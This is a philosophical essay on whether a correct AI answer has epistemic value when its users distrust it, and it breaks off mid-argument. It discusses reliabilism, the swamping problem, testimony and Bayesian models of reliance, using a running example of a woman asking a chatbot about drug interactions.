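# Does a correct AI answer have epistemic value if its users do not trust it?

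## What does it mean to say that a correct answer has epistemic value?

Epistemic value is what makes a belief or an answer good as a matter of truth, knowledge or understanding, apart from any comfort or profit it brings. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, have mostly applied the term to people who look, remember, reason and listen to one another, but it applies just as well to someone who asks a machine a question. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she can take a prescribed medicine with one she bought over the counter. It answers no, which is correct because the two drugs interact badly. But she has no training in pharmacology, and a wrong answer would have looked much the same to her.

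When people call an answer "good", they often don't distinguish between whether it is true, whether the user believes it, and whether she can check it. Here the answer is true, and it remains true whether she accepts it and puts the second box away, dismisses it because a friend told her that chatbots make things up, or reads the section on interactions in the box's leaflet.

Some of what she stands to gain is practical. If she doesn't take the second medicine she avoids harm, but she would also avoid it if she simply forgot to take the medicine. Bondy (2015), in *Epistemic Value*, attaches epistemic value to cognitive successes such as true belief, justified belief, knowledge and understanding, and notes that these often have practical value too. True beliefs about local geography, for example, help people get to work on time. According to the Rebus Community's *Epistemic Value, Duty, and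 Virtue*, the philosopher Duncan Pritchard finds writers on both sides of the debate confusing "epistemic value" with "the value of the epistemic", which is the usefulness of true beliefs or knowledge for other ends. A question about drugs makes this mistake easy because the answer can affect her health. But if she had asked out of curiosity, with no plan to take either drug, one could still ask whether the correct answer left her any better informed.

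### True belief, justification and knowledge

If an AI correctly tells a user that two drugs do not mix, she has a true belief if she believes it. Belief also comes in degrees, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology* (2005) describes a view that scores a person's confidence by its accuracy. The score rises with confidence in what is true and falls with confidence in what is false. On that measure, the user is better off if the answer moves her from 50% to 80% sure, even though she might not yet say that she believes it. If the answer does not change her confidence, her beliefs are no more accurate than before, even though the answer is true.

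Justification makes a belief reasonable or appropriate to hold, rather than just true by luck. The same entry describes Hal, a hypochondriac who believes he has a fatal illness only because he cannot help believing such things, and who happens to have one. His belief is true but unjustified. The entry also describes Julia, whose birth certificate, medical records and whole family give 15 July as her birthday. She is justified in believing it, but her belief is false if all that evidence goes back to a mistake someone made when she was born. A user who thinks that any two pills are dangerous together is in Hal's position when she happens to ask about two that are.

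Philosophers disagree about what justifies a belief, and the disagreement matters when the belief comes from a chatbot. Evidentialists think justification depends on the evidence the believer has. Reliabilists think a belief is justified when it comes from a source that tends to produce mostly true beliefs. Suppose the chatbot has an excellent record on drug interactions, but the woman knows nothing about that record. An evidentialist will ask what evidence she has for her belief. A reliabilist who counts the chatbot as part of the source can call the belief justified even if she has none.

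On the traditional account, knowledge is justified true belief. Most epistemologists think this is nearly right but incomplete. Edmund Gettier showed why with cases in which a justified belief is true by luck. In a well-known case of this kind, Henry drives through a district full of barn facades, happens to look at the only real barn, and believes that he sees a barn. His eyes work well and his belief is true, but he would have been wrong if he had looked at any of the facades. Many epistemologists deny that he knows he is seeing a barn. A user who happens to ask about the one pair of drugs that the chatbot handles correctly is in a similar position.

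### Being told

The woman got the claim that the drugs interact from a chatbot, rather than by observing it or working it out herself. Testimony, in the philosopher's sense, is telling someone something that they believe on the speaker's word. It supplies most of what anyone knows about history, medicine or the news. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) starts from the point that nobody has the time or the means to master every subject, so everyone relies on scientists, journalists and other experts, and increasingly on AI systems that stand between people and those experts.

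It is not clear that a chatbot can testify. Marchal and her co-authors acknowledge that some scholars deny that AI systems have justified beliefs or communicative intentions in the way that people do. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady's influential definition of testimony requires, among other things, that the speaker have the competence, authority or credentials to state the matter truly. Jennifer Lackey's account is less demanding on the hearer's side. She separates what a speaker intends to convey from what a hearer reasonably takes an act of communication to convey. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* points out that her account lets people learn from words whatever the speaker meant by them. This hearer's sense of testimony suits the medicine case well. The woman reads "no" as information about two drugs, which she can reasonably do without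 any theory of what goes on inside the chatbot. Marchal and her co-authors similarly hold, in a footnote, that a system can yield justified outputs without understanding truth, provided that it reliably tracks it.

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a hearer needs her own reasons to think a speaker is reliable. If a friend who is a reliable sports reporter says that the home team won last night, the hearer is clearly justified in believing her, but opinions divide if a stranger says it. Reductionists say the hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker is reliable, and that these reasons cannot rest on testimony. Non-reductionists say she may believe what she hears unless she has good reason to doubt it. For a first-time user, the chatbot is closer to the stranger. It becomes more like the friend only if she has asked it questions before and found out how accurate its answers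 were.

### Trust belongs to the user, reliability to the source

Reliability is the share of a source's answers, on questions of a given kind, that are true. If a chatbot correctly answers 95 of every 100 questions about drug interactions, its reliability on such questions is 95%, whoever is asking and whatever they think of it. The kind of question has to be specified because a source can be more reliable on some kinds than on others. Friends are very good at reporting what music they like and often much worse on politics, and a chatbot that does well on common pairs of drugs may do badly on rare ones, or on doses for small children.

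Trust here means the user's estimate of how likely the source is to be right, and her readiness to act on that estimate. If the woman thinks the chatbot has a 60% chance of being right when it is right 95% of the time, she trusts it less than its record warrants. Philosophers often mean something richer by trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* takes trust between people as the usual model. People can betray that trust, whereas an alarm clock that fails to ring can only disappoint. It would be a stretch to say that a chatbot betrayed anyone, and the simpler sense is enough for asking whether she will believe its answer. The entry also distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the one trusted. It allows that good evidence can justify trusting someone who is not trustworthy.

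Reliability and trust can therefore exist without each other. A chatbot with the 95% record is reliable but not trusted if the woman has read about invented court cases and dismisses every answer it gives her, including this correct one. Another chatbot might be right about half the time but write with complete assurance, and a user who finds this convincing and follows every answer trusts it even though it is unreliable. If the woman trusts this second chatbot and it happens to be right about her two medicines, she ends up with a true belief and no sign that the chatbot is unreliable.

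Two cases from the literature on testimony show that a hearer may be unable to tell the difference. In one, Rebecca, a reliable speaker, tells you that traffic on one highway is bad, and Umar, an unreliable speaker, tells you that another highway is clear. You have no reason to prefer either of them, so you trust them equally. In the other, from Sanford Goldberg, Wilma has long known Fred to be reliable and believes him when he tells her that Barney has been at a conference all day. Fred has, for once, made the story up, and by coincidence it is true. Wilma's trust is reasonable and the statement is correct, but Fred's good record had nothing to do with why it was correct. A reliability figure describes a run of answers and doesn't show how any single answer came about.

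### What the user does, and what she can check

A user relies on an AI when she adopts its answer instead of keeping her own. Adopting a wrong answer is overreliance, and rejecting a correct one is underreliance. People usually rely on an answer because they trust it, but they can also rely on one they don't trust. The woman may think the chatbot is little better than a guess and still not take the second medicine, since skipping one tablet has almost no downside. This fits Richard Holton's account of reliance, which the encyclopedia's entry on trust cites. He argues that to rely on something, a person need only plan around the supposition that it will happen, which she can do even if she has doubts.

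This makes behaviour a poor guide to what a user has learned. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, observe that research on human–AI interaction often counts reliance as appropriate when users accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. This measure treats a user who accepts a correct output after examining the evidence the same as one who accepts it because the look of the interface encouraged her to. Karnatak et al. distinguish between deferring to a system because it is easiest, because sound signals indicate that the answer deserves acceptance, and because misleading signals make it appear to deserve acceptance. They rightly worry most about the misled user, since she may pay close attention to the signals in front of her and still go wrong.

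Verifying an answer means establishing that it is correct by a check that does not rely on the word of its source. In the lawsuit *Mata v. Avianca*, two lawyers submitted a filing that cited non-existent court cases generated by ChatGPT. When others questioned whether the cases existed, one of the lawyers asked ChatGPT whether they were real, and its output reaffirmed that they were. This was not verification because it relied on the source in doubt, whereas a search in a legal database would have been an independent check.

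A link or citation may make verification possible, but it is not verification either. Karnatak and colleagues discuss an evaluation of three legal research tools that ground their answers in retrieved documents. The tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the queries, and some of these responses cited a real source that did not support the claim. Ruling out such a source takes a reader far more work than ruling out an invented case, because she has to read and understand it, whereas she can dismiss an invented case as soon as she fails to find it.

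The woman with the two medicines can read the leaflet or ring a pharmacist. Either way, she would verify the chatbot's answer in the sense just given, but she would be taking the manufacturer's or the pharmacist's word for it, because she cannot test the interaction herself.

### Three questions in one

The question whether a correct AI answer has epistemic value if its users do not trust it is ambiguous, partly because the value could belong to different things. Epistemologists assess mental states, acts, procedures and relations. In the medicine case, the value could belong to the sentence on the screen, the belief the woman forms, or the relation between her and the chatbot. The rest of the ambiguity arises because the same wording can express three different questions.

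Is a correct answer, or the belief it produces, worth more if the source is reliable? We can compare two cases in which the chatbot correctly answers "no" and the woman believes it with the same trust. The only difference is that the chatbot is right 95 times in 100 in one case and no more accurate than a coin toss in the other. Socrates asks a related question in Plato's *Meno* when he asks why knowledge of the road to Larissa should be better than a true belief about it, since either will get the traveller there.

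Does the user gain anything from a correct answer without trusting its source? In this case the chatbot and its record are the same, but the woman doesn't trust it. If she discards the answer, she forms no new belief to assess, so any value the answer has for her must come from something else, such as having led her to consult the pharmacist.

Whether a user can confirm an answer without trusting its source depends on the question, what comes with the answer, and her own skills and time. If a chatbot gives 89 and 97 as the factors of 8,633, anyone can check by multiplying them. A bare "no" in response to a question about two drugs gives her nothing similar to check.

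Karnatak and colleagues ask instead whether a particular user has adequate grounds to rely on, verify, contest or decline to rely on a particular output. That question is sensible for people who design systems, but it combines things that need to be separated here. A user can have good grounds for trusting a source but no way to check it, or can easily check an answer from a source she has every reason to distrust.

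Four positions recur in the debate, and people who agree on all the facts about the woman and her chatbot can still disagree about which is right. Veritists, such as Pritchard in *In Defence of Veritism*, hold that truth is what counts because it is the fundamental epistemic good. Reliabilists also require a reliable source, so that the belief is true partly because of how it was formed, whether or not the believer can tell. Evidentialists and reductionists about testimony hold that the user must herself have reasons to accept the answer, and a good record she doesn't know about does not give her any. Others, such as Jonathan Kvanvig, place the value in what the user can check or understand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* discusses a book in which Kvanvig argues that epistemology should focus above all on understanding, which means grasping how one's beliefs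 about a matter fit together.

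## Is a true answer worth less if it came from an unreliable source?

Suppose the woman with the two medicines has both chatbots on her phone, the one that is right 95% of the time and the one that is no more accurate than a coin toss. She asks one of them about her medicines. It correctly answers "no", and she believes it. Does it matter which chatbot she asked?

Which chatbot she used mattered before she asked, because the better one was much more likely to give her a true answer. Now that she has a true belief, its content and its effect on what she swallows are the same whichever chatbot it came from. Many people will still feel that she is better off having got it from the better chatbot, but philosophers have found it surprisingly hard to say why.

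### The road to Larissa and the cup of coffee

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates says that a man who merely has the right opinion about the road to Larissa is as good a guide as a man who knows it. Meno objects that the man with knowledge will always find the way, while the other will find it only sometimes. Socrates replies that a man with a right opinion is right for as long as he holds it. Meno is thinking of many journeys, and Socrates of one on which the opinion happens to be true. Much of the modern debate repeats this exchange.

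Zagzebski (2003), in *The Search for the Source of Epistemic Good*, compares a true belief to a cup of espresso. A reliable espresso maker is good because espresso is good. Reliability isn't good in itself, since a tap that reliably drips is not good. The machine's value comes from the coffee, so its reliability can't make the coffee more valuable, and a good espresso tastes no better for having come from a reliable machine. She thinks a true belief is likewise no better for having come from a reliable source.

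Philosophers call this the swamping problem, because the value of truth seems to swamp the value of reliability. Pritchard (2016), in *Veritism and Epistemic Value*, sets it out in steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. If a property is valuable only as a means to some further good, it adds no value to a thing that already has that good.
2. Reliability in forming a belief is valuable only as a means to true belief.
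3. So a reliably formed true belief is no more valuable than any other true belief.
4. Knowledge is reliably formed true belief.
5. So knowledge is no more valuable than true belief.

The fourth step is a simplification, since most reliabilists add a condition to exclude lucky cases like Henry's barn. But the third step is what matters for the two chatbots. If it is right, the woman's belief is worth the same whichever chatbot she asked. The 95% chatbot is still better to own, as is the reliable espresso maker.

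Valuing a source for something other than its reliability doesn't make its true answers worth more. Zagzebski points out that a coffee machine could be valuable in its own right without its coffee tasting any better. Likewise, the woman's belief about her medicines would be no better if the good chatbot were also beautifully engineered. The problem also affects theories other than reliabilism. Zagzebski quotes Laurence BonJour, who holds that a believer must have access to what justifies her belief, but also says that justification is valuable only as a means to truth. On his view, too, justification would add no value to a belief that is already true. Pritchard concludes that the problem is really with veritism, which treats every other epistemic good as a means to true belief.

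The first step is less obvious than it looks. In *Reliabilism and the Value of Knowledge*, Goldman and Olsson (2009) compare having $1,000 with having $1,000 and a lottery ticket that has a 10% chance of winning another $1,000. The ticket is valuable only because money is valuable, yet the second option is plainly better because the ticket offers a chance of money other than the original $1,000. Any statement of a principle against counting the same value twice must therefore specify whether the means and the end concern the same item, and Goldman and Olsson admit that such a principle is hard to word properly.

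The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another objection, from J. Adam Carter and Benjamin Jarvis. They argue that anyone who accepts the first step should also accept that a property valuable only as a means to some good adds nothing to a thing that lacks that good. Reliability would then add nothing to the good chatbot's answers, true or false, so it would never make any belief better. Carter and Jarvis find the same conclusion about justification unacceptable. It is easier to accept for a chatbot's reliability, because one can say that reliability was always a merit of the chatbot rather than of any single answer.

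### More true answers later

The lottery ticket suggests a reply to the swamping problem. The good chatbot's reliability adds nothing to the truth of the answer she already has, but it improves her chances of getting other true answers. Goldman and Olsson build their first reply on this. They claim that

A person is more likely to gain further true beliefs of a similar kind if she knows that *p* than if she merely has a true belief that *p*.

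Their example is a driver who must pass two forks on the way to Larissa, with only a navigation system to guide him. The system gives the correct turn at the first fork. If it is reliable, it will probably be right at the second too, but if it was right by chance, he has no such assurance. David Armstrong made a similar point in 1973. According to Olsson's *The Value of Knowledge* (2011), Armstrong thought we care about the difference between knowledge and true belief because someone with mere true belief was right this time but is likely to be wrong the next.

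The difference soon becomes large. If the woman asks ten more questions of the same kind, she can expect 9.5 correct answers from the good chatbot and 5 from the bad one. If each chatbot's errors are independent, the good one has about a 60% chance of getting all ten right, compared with about 0.1% for the bad one.

But this reply depends on four contingent regularities, which Goldman and Olsson list. People tend to meet the same kind of problem again; the method they used last time is usually still available; they tend to use it again if nothing seemed to go wrong; and a method reliable in one situation is usually reliable in similar ones. The second and fourth are somewhat less secure for chatbots. The company may have replaced the model since her last question, and Karnatak and colleagues describe a "jagged frontier" of capability, where systems do impressively well on one task and fail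 unexpectedly at a closely related one. One correct answer may therefore be only weak evidence that the next will be correct.

The third regularity can also work against the woman. She is likely to go back to whichever chatbot last seemed to work, and here that was the bad one. A lucky true answer can therefore lead her back to a source that will get half of her later questions wrong. In that case the answer's origin matters because of what she does next, even though nothing is wrong with the answer itself.

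The extra value depends on such regularities, and Armstrong already allowed that the distinction loses almost all its point if the situation won't come up again. A woman who asks one question about two medicines, and never asks another, gets no further true beliefs from either chatbot. Philosophers such as Jonathan Kvanvig and Wayne Riggs want an explanation on which knowledge is always more valuable than true belief. Goldman and Olsson reply that everyday generalisations allow exceptions, as "birds fly" does for birds with oil on their feathers. Pritchard agrees with them, and I think he is right. The swamping argument implies that knowledge is *never* more valuable than true belief, so an advantage in ordinary conditions would be enough to refute it.

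He rejects the reply for a different reason. A machine that will make good coffee tomorrow is worth having, but that doesn't make today's cup any better. Carter and Rupert (2020) object in much the same way in *Epistemic Value in the Subpersonal Vale*. They say that a reliably produced belief shows that the believer has a useful tool, but they can't see why the tool's value should make the belief more valuable. Goldman and Olsson could answer that they were comparing whole situations, and that a situation that includes the reliable source is better than one that doesn't.

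The woman has both chatbots on her phone, and the quality of her next answer depends on which one she opens. If she chooses at random, she is just as likely to get a good answer next time whichever chatbot told her about the medicines. Any advantage the good chatbot gives her therefore comes from having it and using it. Her belief about these two medicines contributes to that advantage only if asking the good chatbot once makes her more likely to ask it again.

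Goldman and Olsson's second reply, which Goldman prefers, concerns how people come to value things. We value good motives because they usually lead to good actions, and in time we come to value them for themselves, even when nothing comes of them. Goldman and Olsson suggest that we have come to value reliable ways of forming beliefs in the same way. They accept that some things we value as means remain mere means, since relief from a headache is no better when it comes from an aspirin than when it comes by itself. Pritchard objects that a miser also comes to value money for itself, and the miser is mistaken. The reply may well explain why people feel that the answer from the good chatbot is better, but it gives them no reason to think that the feeling is correct.

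### Will the belief last?

Plato's own answer was that knowledge is more lasting than true opinion. Socrates compares true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, which according to legend would run away unless tied down. A true opinion is as useful as knowledge while a person holds it, but the person tends to lose it unless they tie it down by working out why it is true. A traveller who has only a true opinion about the road to Larissa may turn back when the road seems to bend the wrong way.

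The woman may start to doubt the answer if a friend says that he takes both medicines every day and feels fine. Someone who knows how the two drugs affect each other could explain the risk to him. The woman knows only that she was told "no", and either chatbot would have told her that. Plato thinks a belief becomes secure when the believer works out the reasons for it herself, so in his view a reliable source would not be enough.

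Olsson has defended a version of the idea in which reliability does help to keep a belief in place. As Carter and Rupert explain it, people keep track of where their beliefs came from. An unreliable source will sooner or later lead them into failures they notice, and they then start to doubt everything they got from it, including what was true. The woman who asked the bad chatbot would notice that it had answered some other question wrongly and drop her true belief about the medicines as well.

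Carter and Rupert doubt that people keep such records accurately enough. A person's eyesight may be reliable in general but unreliable under water, so she has to record her successes and failures under the right heading. The woman would have to notice, for example, that the chatbot is good on common drugs and poor on rare ones. If she files everything under "the chatbot", she may keep or drop the wrong beliefs. Drug questions also provide very little feedback. If she skips the second medicine, nothing happens, whether or not the answer was right.

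Trust also does at least as much as reliability to keep a belief in place. If a user distrusts a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, she'll drop its true answer as soon as someone contradicts it. If she is devoted to a chatbot that is right only half the time, she may keep its true answer for life, but she would keep its false answers too. This fits a point that Olsson's survey attributes to Sherrilyn Roush, that the valuable thing is a belief that changes when it should, which stability alone doesn't guarantee. If she believes that two drugs are dangerous together and pharmacologists later find that they are safe, a very stable belief would keep her from correcting her mistake.

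### Right by luck

A more familiar complaint about the bad chatbot is that the woman got the true answer by luck. The people in Gettier's cases have what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "very solid grounds" for their beliefs, but a coin-toss chatbot doesn't give her such grounds. It could easily have told her "yes", so on almost any strict account she doesn't know that the drugs interact.

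Even the good chatbot can be right by luck. Olsson's survey mentions Goldman's point that Henry's eyesight is reliable in general but not in a district full of barn facades. Similarly, if the good chatbot does no better than chance on some small group of medicines that includes her two, its correct answer was luck, even though it is right 95% of the time overall.

In a weaker sense, "know" just means "believe truly", and the source of the belief doesn't matter. Goldman and Olsson ask how many people in a room know that Vienna is the capital of Austria. We would count everyone who has the information, including anyone who got it from a source they knew to be untrustworthy. Likewise, a nurse who asks which patients in the waiting room know that these two drugs don't mix would count the woman without asking where she heard it.

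In the strict sense of "knowledge", one chatbot can give the woman knowledge and the other can't. This doesn't solve the swamping problem, because it identifies what she lacks with the second chatbot without showing that she is worse off for lacking it. Pritchard asks why the absence of luck should add value to a true belief if reliability adds none. Mark Kaplan argued in 1985 that solving Gettier's problem would do nothing to advance our understanding of inquiry. Olsson thinks Kaplan overlooked that other people can fairly criticise a belief that depends on a false assumption, even if the belief is true. He also finds in Kant the idea that knowledge is something a person can pass on. The woman who relied on a coin toss isn't entitled to tell her sister that the drugs interact, and if her sister asks how she knows, she can't give a good reason.

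Zagzebski, Riggs and John Greco look for the extra value in the believer. They argue that a person who knows something deserves credit for reaching the truth, as a person does for a good action but an espresso machine doesn't for good espresso. This account fits a pharmacologist who has worked out the interaction better than it fits people who simply ask. In Jennifer Lackey's example, Morris arrives in Chicago and gets correct directions to the Sears Tower from the first adult he sees. He seems to know the way, but the passer-by deserves most of the credit. Pritchard gives Morris a little credit for asking an adult rather than a child. The woman might deserve as much for opening the better chatbot if she chose it for a good reason.

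Carter and Rupert describe two people who believe that something is a theorem. One has worked through the proof step by step, and the other believes it because he likes the font. Both beliefs are true, but the first person is surely in a better position. I doubt this case shows that reliability itself adds value, however, because the first person can also see why the theorem is true, and we may be admiring her understanding.

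Pritchard thinks that veritists can accept the swamping argument and lose nothing important. Strictly, it implies only that knowledge has no more *epistemic* value than true belief, and knowledge may still be more valuable overall, for practical reasons among others. This seems to me the most defensible position on the chatbots. If the woman has a true belief and truth is the only fundamental epistemic good, the coin-toss chatbot has given her as much of that good on this question as the other would have. She is still worse off, because she can't act on the answer as safely and is less likely to get a true one next time.

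### Can a reliable chatbot give her knowledge?

Even if reliability affects whether she knows, it may not be enough, since nobody can follow everything that happens inside such a system. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek developed computational reliabilism to address this situation in computer simulations, and Durán has since extended it to some forms of machine learning. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, quote the theory's central claim that a person's belief in a proposition related to the results is justified if it comes from a reliable computational process.

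Durán and Formanek also want people to have reasons to think the process is reliable. They name four sources of such reasons: verification and validation, robustness tests, the history of successful and unsuccessful uses, and expert knowledge. For the chatbot, this could mean comparing its answers with an established list of interactions, asking the same question in different words, reviewing its record in clinics, and consulting pharmacologists. Much of the theory's appeal is that nearly all of this can be done without explaining how the model arrived at a given "no".

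Schmidt and Blatt object that beliefs never come from a computer alone, because someone has to interpret the output. They discuss a robot that helps emergency workers explore dangerous buildings and labels the objects it detects, for instance "door, 100%". A novice may conclude that there is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The same output can thus be part of a reliable process in one person and an unreliable one in another, so they conclude that we should assess the reliability of the whole process, including the person.

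Some invented numbers show how much this changes. Suppose the good chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 95 right. If a user believes every answer, 95% of her new beliefs are true. Another user believes only the 50 answers that sound most confident, and these happen to include all five mistakes, so only 90% of her new beliefs are true. A pharmacist using the coin-toss chatbot accepts its 50 correct answers and spots 48 of the 50 wrong ones, so about 96% of what she accepts is true. An unreliable chatbot can therefore be part of a reliable way of forming beliefs, although here the reliability comes almost entirely from the pharmacist's ability to spot mistakes. A user who distrusts the good chatbot and believes none of its answers gets no justified beliefs from it.

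Schmidt and Blatt also argue that how reliable a source must be depends on the stakes. One mistake in twenty is fine for a pub quiz but alarming for prescriptions. They expect most users to depend on certification by institutions, because they can't run the tests themselves. The woman would then have good grounds for trusting the chatbot, but she would be taking an institution's word that the chatbot is reliable.

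A different worry is that the chatbot can't give the woman knowledge because it has none. This worry depends on the principle that a hearer can come to know something on a speaker's word only if the speaker knows it. Philosophers call principles of this kind "counter-closure". In the version for inference, a person knows a conclusion only if she knows the premises she drew it from. If a chatbot has no beliefs, it knows nothing, and by the testimony principle even the 95% chatbot could leave the woman with only a true belief.

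Both versions face well-known counterexamples. Ted Warfield imagines a speaker who counts 53 people at his talk and concludes that his 100 handouts will be enough. He counted one person twice, so there are really 52. His premise is false, so he can't know it, yet he surely knows he has enough handouts. Lackey imagines a schoolteacher who doesn't believe in evolution but teaches it accurately because that is her job. Her pupils seem to learn something she doesn't know, since she doesn't believe it. A defender of the principle can reply that the scientists behind the textbook did know it, and that the teacher only passed it on.

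That defence would help the chatbot as well. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, holds that language models reliably transmit information that people have already justified. If so, the pharmacologists who studied the two drugs had the knowledge, and the chatbot links them to the woman. Another defence drops the comparison with speakers. Armstrong gives the example of a person who gains knowledge by reading a thermometer, and nobody thinks the thermometer must know the temperature first. Whether a chatbot is more like a speaker or a thermometer is a separate dispute, but counter-closure rules out knowledge only if the chatbot is like a speaker and the principle withstands the teacher example. Neither defence works for the coin-toss chatbot, because even if somebody knew the answer, what the chatbot printed didn't depend on it closely enough.

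### Should she have to see the basis of the answer?

Hila accepts that language models can be reliable but thinks that knowledge also requires justification the believer can reflect on. A person should understand the basis on which a claim counts as true or, where she can't, consistently assess the reliability of her sources. She has a duty to do this within her areas of competence. Without the second option, nobody could learn much from a doctor. It also means that the standard differs between users. A pharmacist should know why the drugs interact, but it might be enough for the woman to have looked into the chatbot's record.

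Karnatak and colleagues also require "epistemic access", meaning that a user can inspect, interpret and contest the basis of an output. She should be able to see which evidence supports which claim and why the system retrieved it. They draw on Edward Craig's account of a good informant, who must be competent and show some detectable sign of it. A "no" without an explanation fails this test, even when it comes from the 95% chatbot.

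It is sensible to demand access from people who build medical or legal tools, but making it a condition on knowledge would rule out too much of what we ordinarily count as knowledge. Most people can't inspect the basis of a thermometer reading or a blood test, and we don't usually conclude that they never know their own temperature. Karnatak and colleagues ask when reliance is warranted, not whether the woman knows. Durán and Formanek's theory can therefore be right about what justifies her belief even if the demand for access is right about what a responsible designer owes her.

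### Should anyone defer to a chatbot?

Karnatak and colleagues count it as deference when users treat a system's claims as inputs to their own reasoning. In a stronger sense, a person defers to an authority when she lets its word replace her own reasons, as many patients do with their doctors.

Arguments against deferring to language models in the stronger sense often start from Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit as speech produced without concern for whether it is true. A language model generates text that is likely given its training, and critics infer that its output deserves no more respect than a bluffer's, even when it is correct. I don't find this convincing by itself. A thermometer has no concern for the truth either, but we can rely on it if its readings depend on the temperature. People can test whether a chatbot's answers depend on the facts in the same way by checking its record.

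A better reason for caution, which Karnatak and colleagues point out, is that users may not notice when a chatbot has moved from something it does well to something it does badly, because its wrong answers are just as fluent. People who defer to a human specialist usually have a rough idea of where her speciality ends. Hila also worries that if many people accept reliable answers without understanding them, fewer will be able to supply the kind of justification on which those answers originally depended. His argument for this prediction is philosophical, but the worry would apply even to a chatbot that never made a mistake.

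The woman can treat the answer as evidence without deferring to it. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that her two medicines interact, and the good chatbot is right 95% of the time whether or not two drugs interact. If it reports an interaction, her estimate should rise to about 83%, since 0.2 × 0.95 / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 0.83. That is high enough to leave the second box closed until she has rung a pharmacist. If she knows that the other chatbot is no better than chance, the same true answer from it should leave her estimate at 20%.

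## What is a correct answer worth to a user who cannot tell that it is correct?

The woman with the two medicines also asks the chatbot whether to take her tablets with food or on an empty stomach. She thinks the doctor said "with food", and is about 60% sure. The chatbot answers "on an empty stomach". She has no leaflet to hand, so she can rely only on her memory and her opinion of the chatbot.

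### When she should change her mind

Call "with food" option A and "on an empty stomach" option B, and let *t* be her trust, the probability she gives to the chatbot being right. By Bayes' rule, once she has read the answer,

odds of B = (0.4 / 0.6) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

The first fraction is the odds she gave B before she asked. The second is how many times more likely the chatbot is to answer "B" if B is true than if A is true. B becomes more likely than A when the resulting odds exceed 1, which happens when *t* exceeds 0.6. If her trust is 0.9, the odds are 6 to 1, so she is about 86% sure of B and switches. If her trust is 0.55, the probability of B rises only from 40% to 45%, and she stays with A. With two options, she should switch when she trusts the chatbot more than her own answer.

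Now suppose she faces 100 questions like this one and is 60% confident in one option each time. Assume that her confidence is calibrated, so she is right on 60 of them, and that the chatbot's mistakes are independent of hers and equally common whichever option is true. On average, the answers would be distributed as follows.

| | Chatbot right 90% of the time | Chatbot right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
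| Both right | 54 | 30 |
| She is wrong, chatbot right | 36 | 20 |
| She is right, chatbot wrong | 6 | 30 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 20 |

With the better chatbot, a user whose trust is 0.9 adopts every answer and gets 90 right, while a user whose trust is 0.55 always keeps her own answer and gets 60 right. With the coin-toss chatbot, the more trusting user gets 50 right, fewer than if she had never asked.

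In 54 of the good chatbot's 90 correct answers, she would have made the same choice anyway, so the whole benefit comes from the 36 that correct her. The coin-toss chatbot would correct her 20 times, but because she can't tell which of its answers are correct, she would have to accept 30 mistakes to get those corrections. The value of a correct answer to her therefore depends on the wrong answers she can't distinguish from it.

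The distrustful user never acts on the good chatbot's answers, but she still gains something from them because her confidence moves a little towards the truth. The average squared gap between her confidence and the truth, where 0 is perfect, falls from 0.24 to about 0.21, whereas it falls to 0.09 for the user with the right level of trust.

Most people are surer about some questions than others. Suppose a user is 60% sure on half of the questions and 95% sure on the other half, and the chatbot is right 90% of the time on both. She gets 77.5% right by herself and 90% if she always follows the chatbot. If she follows it only where she is less sure, she gets 92.5%. Researchers call it complementary performance when a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. It seems to be uncommon in practice. *ComplLLM* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which people working with an AI did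 worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone.

### What the answer adds to what she already knows

The arithmetic above assumed independent errors, and that assumption often fails. A doctor and a diagnostic AI may both be going by the same blood test. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, build a model of this situation. They define the value of a piece of information as the largest reduction in expected loss that someone could get by using it optimally. Writing *H* for what the human knows and *A* for the AI's output, what the AI is worth to her is the marginal value

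v(A | H) = v(A, H) − v(H)

An AI's answer adds almost nothing for a user if it mostly repeats evidence she has already weighed, however accurate the AI is. But it can also be worth more to her than to someone with no other information. Amin and colleagues describe a rare disease that a doctor treats only above some level of confidence. As an invented example, suppose 1% of patients have the disease, the doctor treats when its probability is above 50%, and her examination finding and the AI's result are each 20 times likelier in a patient who has it. Either finding alone raises the probability to about 17%, so she does nothing. Together they raise it to about 80%, so she treats.

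More information can leave real people worse off, though it never harms an ideal reasoner, who can ignore it. In the model, the benefit of AI assistance is its marginal value minus a penalty for using it badly, and the penalty can be larger. Amin and colleagues focus on correlation neglect, the mistake of treating overlapping evidence as independent. Suppose a blood test has made a doctor 60% sure of a diagnosis, and an AI gives the same diagnosis based on the same test. If she treats this as an independent opinion from a source that is right 60% of the time, her confidence rises to 69%, which could be enough to make her operate even though she has learned nothing new.

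How much harm double-counting does depends on how much the AI's evidence overlaps with the user's. When the overlap is low, even people who double-count gain from the AI. When it is moderate, a weak AI makes their decisions worse, and only a much more accurate one improves them. When it is high, the assisted human is never the best choice, however accurate the AI is, and the decision should go to either the human alone or the AI alone. These results come from a model and depend on people combining evidence in the way it assumes. But they show that a user can know exactly how often an AI is right and still misuse its answers because she doesn't know what they were based on.

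### Why average trust is the wrong target

A user who trusts an AI too little rejects correct answers, and one who trusts it too much gives up some of her own correct judgements. Matching her trust to the AI's accuracy isn't enough to prevent this, because she may still accept wrong answers and reject correct ones. Suppose an AI is right on 70 of 100 two-option questions, and two users, Ann and Beth, each accept 70 of its answers, so their acceptance rates match its accuracy. Ann accepts at random. She takes 49 correct answers and 21 wrong ones, and only 9 of the 30 she rejects are wrong, so she finishes with 58 right. Beth accepts exactly the 70 correct answers and rejects the 30 wrong ones, so she gets all 100 right.

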